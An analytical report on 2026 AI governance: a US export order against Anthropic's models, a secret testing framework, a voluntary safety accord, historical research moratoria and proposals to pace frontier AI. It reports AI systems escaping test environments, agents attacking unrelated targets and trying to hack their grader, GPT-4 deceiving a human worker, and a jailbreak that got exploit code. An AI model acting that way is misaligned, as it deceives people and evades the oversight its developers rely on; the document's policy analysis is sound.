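Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners who used it to defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model. His reason, given in a letter that Reuters obtained, was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*).

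American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered a French engineer in Texas as well as a customer in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If that is right, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the government did not publish the order or any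 evidence against the conclusion.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department fairly regularly sends these letters to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented. The law also exempts most decisions under it from the usual rules on public notice and court review, so Anthropic's best option was to negotiate.

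Anthropic trained a new safety filter, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. It also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. In the letter ending the licence requirement, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on how it releases future models, 9to5Mac reported. The controls ended on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

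Nobody outside the government knows why it singled out Anthropic. In February, during a dispute over military use of Claude, the defence department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer suspected that the export order was another attempt to punish the company. There is no proof of that, but the order's secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

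### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says their "participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the government approved each of about 20 partners. OpenAI objected that this should not become the normal process. On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad launch.

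US officials finished the voluntary framework around the end of July but did not publish it. It covers closed models, which companies submit under agreed security terms, and does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chinese developers, who make some of the best open models, have no reason to take part. The framework therefore mainly affects American companies that want to stay on good terms with their government.

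On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the next day that it was still secret. The non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all. The framework itself takes up seven of those pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*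 (2026).

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government has in effect created a licensing system. He says no single step amounts to licensing, but together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to a request, but two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

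In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that secrecy keeps the public from knowing which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

People on the right share this diagnosis, so Conner's politics do not explain it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued as early as 26 June that a supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory approval.

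Conner also accuses the administration of contradicting its own order. The charge is legally weak, because the clause against licensing applies only to the section it appears in, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing laws, including export law. But it is fair as a political criticism, since a company that read the order on 2 June would not have expected to need permission on 12 June.

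"Licensing" accurately describes those few weeks, when Anthropic needed an export licence to serve foreign users and OpenAI waited for approval. Two cases in one month don't prove that a permanent system exists, but the secrecy makes it impossible to rule one out.

A hidden system is also easy to abuse. Conner imagines a president who gives one political party early access to the best models before an election, or who holds back one company's model while letting a rival release its own. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may need to stop a dangerous model quickly. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do this, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional right to overrule the decision.

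### The accord of 29 September

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed tests in which their models had reached systems outside the test environment. Trump responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official name for all AI, so the accord isn't limited to superintelligence in the usual sense. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

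Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from getting into outside systems in unintended ways.
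2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

The layers closely resemble the rules for company accounts that Congress imposed in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. Listed companies in the United States must have internal financial controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees the outside auditor. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord, by contrast, creates no legal duty, so a company that skips an audit breaks only a promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies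 should police themselves.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. Basu (2026) recounts both events in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. An internal team is of little use if executives can ignore it. The board committee could help prevent this if its members are independent enough, but outsiders may have no way to tell whether they are.

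The accord acknowledges that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks celebrated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The promises may still have some legal force, because a company that falsely and publicly claimed to follow the accord could be breaking consumer law or California's SB 53.

### The limits of borrowed law

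European product law worked for toys because a toy's purpose and dangers are largely fixed when it leaves the factory, so a standard can describe them. This is only partly true of a hiring tool and hardly true of a general-purpose model. American export controls work best on goods with a few known buyers. A chatbot has millions of users whose nationality nobody has checked, so an order aimed at foreign spies also shut out American programmers.

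The two systems also work at very different speeds. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for hiring tools will apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years later, though companies know what the law will require of them and can challenge a decision in court. The American government stopped Fable 5 three days after its release. Most people would have been grateful for the speed if the flaw had really let criminals break into banks. But no company could have known beforehand what would trigger such an order, because the administration was making policy case by case without clear rules, as Axios' *AI+ Government* observed in June.

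Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other leaders that the export order showed the danger of relying on American models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*, which reports his warning, calls for transparent and consistent decisions about when to restrict a model. European companies that used Fable 5 lost access to it on 12 June because of a decision in Washington, and the AI Act gave them no protection.

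Neither government had a good standard to apply. The EU postponed its duties while it waited for standards on high-risk AI, and the United States acted without any agreement on how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards must be before a government steps in. Anthropic is now drafting a scale for rating such flaws with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each flaw on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. A government could use such a scale to explain an emergency order or to decide against one. But the scale would apply to the companies writing it, much as Europe's standards apply to firms on its standards committees.

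## The 2023 pause letter and earlier research moratoria

In March 2023, when neither the European Union nor the United States had binding rules for frontier models, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called for companies to voluntarily halt, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. The halt was to be public and verifiable and include every leading developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Products already on sale and most AI research could continue.

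During the six-month pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that companies followed them. Any system that met the rules was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial, but the letter did not explain how a developer could reach it. The letter also called on governments to create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm and fund safety research.

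The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu signed the letter, which eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. It leaked before its planned launch, and someone added false signatures.

No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, though he didn't present this as a pause. Musk launched xAI in July. *The right way to regulate AI* (Oman Observer, June 2024), a commentary by an economist, found no discernible pause, but added that nobody had yet released a system significantly more powerful than GPT-4.

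### Six months for what?

The institute argued that companies were racing to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. It had some evidence of danger. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model designed to find medicines could propose chemical weapons instead, and in a test GPT-4 had tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The companies were indeed racing. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within about two months, and Google responded by saying it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. The institute suspected that the companies would like a pause but that none dared to stop alone.

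In the commentary, the economist accepted that a pause might be advisable, but wanted the fears to rest on more than speculation, since a halt would also delay better cancer detection and tools for disabled people. The economist preferred small experiments with AI, continual research into its effects, and ways to make its adoption easier to reverse. This is good advice for a hospital trying out a new product, but it is less useful to a developer about to train a much larger model, who can't find out what the model will be able to do without training it.

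Critics also had good reason to attack the threshold, because the letter didn't define "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute later suggested comparing models by the computing power used to train them, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so a competitor could not have known whether its next model exceeded the threshold. Legislators have since avoided this problem by writing a number into the law.

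The six-month limit caused more trouble. The institute admitted that the safety measures it wanted would take longer than that, and hoped the pause would at least build the political will for them. When people worried that other countries would overtake the United States, it replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Both claims are plausible, but together they weaken the proposal, because a pause long enough to produce and test good safety rules might also have been long enough for a rival to catch up. It is also doubtful that safety researchers could have done much with the time in 2023, although some developers now argue that extra time has become useful.

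The letter argued that a pause was possible because society had stopped dangerous technologies before. It cited human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Days later, the institute also cited the recombinant DNA research that biologists had halted in the 1970s.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague, Robert Pollack, phoned to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the experiment. When a new method made such work much easier two years later, worried biologists asked the US National Academy of Sciences for advice,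 and the Academy turned to Berg.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The 11 signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the halt to last until someone had assessed the hazards better or found a way to contain them, and they called for an international meeting early the next year to review progress.

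The letter had no legal force, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funded most of this research in the United States, could withhold grants. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US commission on human cloning, also found no known breach. But nobody inspected laboratories, so a breach would have become known only if a colleague talked or the researcher published the result.

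About 150 people, including 16 journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They had learned little about the danger in the intervening seven months. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) calls early estimates of the risk "difficult and intuitive". But the participants realised that biologists could build weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. This gave them a way to restart the work before they knew how dangerous it was.

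They recommended that most experiments resume, with containment that matched the estimated risk. For the safest work, researchers only had to wear a lab coat and not eat, drink or smoke in the laboratory. The most dangerous work required air locks, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, and a shower on the way out. Some experiments remained off limits, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous organisms. James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against the final document.

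An NIH committee adopted the draft as interim rules on the day the conference ended, and the agency issued full guidelines in July 1976. These had four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so feeble that only one in 100 million would survive outside. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so if all of it escaped, about

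1,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 10,000

would survive. This helps to explain why the Asilomar statement had treated large cultures as riskier than small ones and wanted several kinds of barrier at once.

The guidelines also allowed for changes, and the NIH relaxed them within a few years as experience showed that the dangers were minimal. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

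### How breaches came out

A case from after the moratorium shows how hard it was to detect a violation. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the gene for rat insulin. He used a carrier molecule that an NIH committee had approved but the agency's director had not yet certified, and he had apparently not understood the difference. After his department head consulted the NIH, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The laboratory's directors announced the achievement at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach. The public learned of it in September from a reporter at *Science*. Nearly 20 years later, a patent lawsuit uncovered facts that the university's and the NIH's investigations had missed.

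The carrier turned out to be safe, so the mistake did no harm. But it happened during a race to clone a valuable gene, and AI developers work under that kind of pressure all the time.

The consequences were more serious in 1980, when Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. This punishment worked because academic scientists depend on reputation and public money. An AI company that broke a voluntary pause might lose some goodwill, but it could still sell its model.

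It is hard to say whether the rules would have protected anyone if the danger had been real. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for an AI safety institute, Grace (2015) imagines that organisms escape once a month and that good precautions halve the rate. If the organism causes a stomach ache, people suffer half as many. But if a single escape would destroy civilisation, the average wait for disaster only grows from one month to two. Grace also notes that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. She doubts that the scientists would have stopped indefinitely without strong evidence of danger, since many wanted to get on with their experiments and avoid regulation.

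### Gain-of-function research

Around 2012, after two research groups made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, scientists suspended H5N1 research for about a year. In October 2014, after safety breaches with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments intended to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more easily spread among mammals (Congressional Research Service, *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*).

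The government could stop only research it funded. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reports that the government encouraged researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily, but a privately funded or foreign laboratory could carry on. Grant applications and progress reports might have revealed forbidden work in a federally funded laboratory, but work funded by others left no such records. Even federally funded work did not stop entirely. In Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, the director of the NIH says that the agency continued to assess and fund some of these experiments throughout the pause.

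Officials used the pause to review the risks and benefits. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) expected the process to end in 2015, but the pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. That took until December 2017, more than three years after the pause began. In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight. Experts still disagreed about whether those studies were worth doing, and some critics objected when the pause ended.

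A review process replaced the federal funding ban. Before the health department could fund research that would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, an independent panel had to assess the proposal's safety, benefits, risks and ethics, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017). *Certified Safe* proposes a similar requirement for very large AI models, whose developers would need permission before training them. In May 2025, Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

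### One history, two lessons

The Future of Life Institute treats Asilomar as proof that scientists can stop. It says the pause built public trust and that biotechnology then advanced faster. Cook-Deegan is more cautious. He thinks scientists respected the rules because they were flexible and made scientific sense, and that scientists would probably have broken more burdensome or dubious rules more often. He compares the moratorium to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps after an accident, which is much easier to accept than a permanent limit on their engines.

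The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases of self-governance that somewhat resemble AI. Self-governance was more likely when the field was small, the risk was easy to see, respected scientists supported action, and the government looked ready to intervene. AI in 2023 met some of these conditions.

The pause proposed in 2023 needed fewer participants than the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, because only a few companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4. But the biologists largely ran their own laboratories, while an AI researcher who wanted to stop had to persuade the company's executives and investors, who had far more to lose. Recombinant DNA also had no practical applications yet in 1975, whereas AI companies were already competing for customers by 2023.

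In 2000 many of the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference returned there with lawyers, ethicists and others. The participants concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited the field, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to regulate themselves. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes the meeting and objects to the AI letter on similar grounds. It argues that the Asilomar approach lets the people who build a technology decide which dangers count. The 1975 conference left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, for example, although both worried the public at the time.

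AI development was also more secretive than biology. Biologists published their results to get credit, so colleagues had a fair idea of who was doing what. A company can earn money from a model while revealing almost nothing about its training.

AI researchers also agreed less about the danger than molecular biologists had in 1974. Leading molecular biologists had called for the 1974 halt, and the field went along with it, although Watson soon changed his mind. Bengio and Russell supported the 2023 letter, but many other researchers thought it was hype. Yet in a survey of 51 experts from that period, 93% agreed that leading developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. Some people who wouldn't pause over a general worry might therefore do so in response to a particular finding.

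Both halts in biology were narrow. The 1974 moratorium covered two types of experiment for seven months, and the longer one covered federal money for work on three kinds of virus, with exceptions. They are good evidence that a limited halt can hold for as long as it takes to write rules. They provide little evidence about whether a complete or lasting halt would hold, because nobody attempted one in either field.

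### A pause that a failed test sets off

In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, designed a halt that begins with a particular finding. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Suppose an evaluation shows that one company's new model can help design a pathogen. The process has five steps:

1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous abilities such as this one.
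2. The company whose model failed stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. All of them also restrict access to similar models already in use.
4. The company isolates the failed model, and investigators work out why it failed and how to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the test it failed.

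The third step is the important addition because if one company discovers a dangerous ability in its model, competitors with similar models may be about to do the same, and a company that stops alone falls behind. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, from the easiest to set up to the most reliable.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who makes developers comply | Who decides when to resume |
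|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Agreement between developers | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor, under a contract with each developer | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

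They thought the shared auditor was the best compromise for now, and wanted a legal requirement eventually. Contracts are a weak way to enforce a pause, because a developer that expects to earn billions from a model can break the agreement and pay the penalty. A regulator has more power, but a law takes time to pass, and companies may lobby to weaken it.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to the second version. If three airlines agreed not to add any flights for six months, the authorities would suspect a plot to keep fares high, whatever reason the airlines gave. AI companies that agree to delay their products could face the same suspicion. EU treaty law bans agreements that restrict competition, and the Sherman Act does much the same in the United States, where courts may not accept public safety as a defence.

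Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways for companies to pause without breaking competition law. Each company could promise to pause without discussing it with its rivals. A shared auditor could tell the other companies when one fails a test, so that competitors never have to talk to each other. Companies could also consult the competition authorities first or ask for an exemption, which governments have granted to other industries. A legal requirement to pause would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the state instead of making a deal among themselves.

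The scheme also depends on how bad a result has to be to count as a failure and which models are "similar" to the one that failed, but Alaga and Schuett leave both definitions to others. Without them, a company could insist that a rival's failure has nothing to do with its own model. A company might also provoke a pause, either to hold back its competitors if it is in the lead or to catch up if it has fallen behind. Even a pause that everyone respects could lead to a sudden jump in ability if developers spend it improving their methods on smaller models, then apply all the improvements at once when they return to full-sized training. The 2023 letter had the same weakness, because it called for a pause on only the largest training runs.

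Alaga and Schuett thought people exaggerated the risk that a pause would let China catch up. They expected pauses to be short and American export controls to keep the best chips out of China. They also thought fear of the Communist Party's reaction gave Chinese companies less reason to build advanced language models. The quality of Chinese open models has since undermined that last argument, and any long pause would have to include their developers.

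## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

None of the leading developers took up the call for a pause in 2023. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the whole industry to slow down, and both companies had held back some of their own work.

### A warning from inside the companies

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic said AI systems might soon design and build their own successors with little human help. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, its main evidence came from its own engineers. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few per cent before early 2025, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Anthropic said this recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. But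 it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI, and suggested the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa replied that the figures showed a helpful tool rather than "a great leap". He also doubted that Anthropic really wanted to slow down. The company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, which made its case less convincing.

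In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter. They argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical or political means to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

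This made it easy for people with different views of the danger to sign the letter. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thought the world was already in a deadly race and had to slow down to survive. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. By one count on 28 July, the signatories made up only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, but they included many of the people who direct the research.

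News of the attack on Hugging Face had come out shortly before. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The model was about the same size as GPT-5.6, which customers could already use. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that isolating a highly capable model was not enough to contain it.

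### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the acceleration he had seen since the summer as AI took over more of the work of building AI. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which he thought people dismissed too easily because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could hijack computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

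The forecast is specific enough to check by September 2027. It combines two claims that need separate evidence. The July attack is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developer never wanted. It is much weaker evidence that agents will soon be able to take over the internet, where they would face many defenders with AI systems of their own.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

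1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. These embedded evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, partly because some of these agreements could break competition law.
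3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk agreed the same day. Altman had already discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter aimed largely at investors, that Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, also agreed within hours, while Huang of Nvidia dissented.

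The third step has several levels. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Getting rival states to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

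The comparison shows why a rival might accept a limit, but not how anyone would enforce one. Research can speed up without any visible change to a data centre, so some plans for an international agreement focus on inspecting chips.

### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have done much with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

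This answers the technical part of the 2023 letter well, but not the political part. Governments could have trained inspectors, written rules on reporting incidents and decided who could order a halt without a deceptive model, but in 2026 they were still arguing about all three.

If more capable models are always better subjects for safety research, the argument also implies that there will always be a reason to build the next one before slowing down. Amodei would presumably reply that current models already present more problems than researchers have had time to study. That seems right after the events of the summer, but the case for slowing then depends on companies moving people and computing power to safety work.

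### Evaluators and bank examiners

The precedent for embedded evaluators is banking supervision. At the largest American banks, government examiners work alongside the staff, read confidential records and look at how the bank manages its risks. They can spot problems before the bank publishes its accounts and demand changes before any customer loses money.

An AI evaluator in a similar position could notice things that a test before release would miss. Suppose a company promises not to use a new model for research until the model has passed certain checks. An outside tester who gets the model a month later can't tell whether the company kept that promise. Amodei has in mind an evaluator with a desk, a badge and a company laptop, who might see the research team using the model in its own projects.

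Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the best criticism of this comparison. Bank examiners are there because the law requires it, and a bank that obstructs them risks severe penalties. Anthropic invited its evaluators, so it can also ask them to leave. Karpf thinks the arrangement looks more like Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an evaluator earning a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk to eventually apply for one.

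Legal powers would solve the first problem but only part of the second, since bank examiners also leave for better-paid jobs at banks. Access also doesn't guarantee that supervisors will act on what they find. The Federal Reserve admitted in 2023 that its supervisors had found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed, but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Embedded evaluators would need a duty to report their findings to someone who can stop the work.

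### Five rules for a new law

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

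The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh gives the fullest account of its five parts.

| Rule | What it would require | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The developer assesses the model's dangers and discloses serious incidents | Whenever training or internal use of a frontier model begins |
| Testing and auditing | A government agency, or a private tester it licenses, checks for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks | Before release, and for models still inside the company |
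| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders check that safety practices work as the company describes | Continuously |
| Speed limit | The developer waits before using a much better model to improve the next one | After training |
| Pacing the frontier | A model may not pass a set level of ability unless its safety and security have improved to match | At each level |

This goes well beyond the plan that Anthropic published in June, because the government could block a training run inside the company as well as a release. Parekh thinks the second and fifth rules together come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model for lack of safeguards even if it posed no immediate danger. Amodei wants a defined legal process for such decisions to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. The request is reasonable, since Anthropic lost its best models to an unpublished order in June.

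In September, Amodei considered two ways of slowing the frontier: limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, and setting thresholds for what models can do. He now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer. A company can continue if it improves its safeguards quickly but has to wait if it neglects them.

Thresholds would be harder to administer. An auditor can measure how much computing power a research team uses, but an agency that sets a threshold has to decide which abilities matter, how to test them, and what level of security is enough for each. The same problems make it hard to approve AI the way regulators approve aircraft.

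Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue instead for a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, the capped share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the difference goes to serving customers, so companies could keep earning money from existing models. But research depends on more than computing power, and a company could get more from the permitted share by choosing its experiments better. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by about a year.

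### The speed limit on self-improvement

The speed limit, the most unusual part of the outline, would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the reaction from running away.

Simple arithmetic shows how such a rule would work. Suppose a new model would let researchers work *s* times as fast as the old one, and the company has to wait *w* days before using it. Work continues with the old model in the meantime. The company does *w* days of work at the old speed, which the new model would have done in *w*/*s* days, so the wait costs

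*w* − *w*/*s* = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait sets research back 20 days. If it makes research three times as fast, the same wait sets it back 40. The rule therefore has little effect when models improve gradually and more when a new model is much better than the last, as one would want from a rule meant to slow AI development.

The formula assumes that the company doesn't finish another generation during the wait. If it would otherwise produce a new model every 20 days, a 60-day wait would at first leave its researchers using a model three generations old. In that case the rule would slow the cycle a great deal.

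Even so, the total delay may be modest. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the rule in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because research continued during the wait, using an AI that was only slightly worse. These estimates depend on assumptions about how quickly AI can speed up research, which nobody has been able to check. But even the 126-day delay is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei said would make a great difference.

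A law would also have to define "significantly more capable", or a company could divide one large improvement into several small ones and never have to wait. Parekh says Amodei credits OpenAI with a new way to measure capability based on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A single number would be easier for a regulator to use and harder to dispute than a list of abilities. But a small improvement in prediction could come with a large improvement in hacking or research, so the number might miss what the rule is meant to control.

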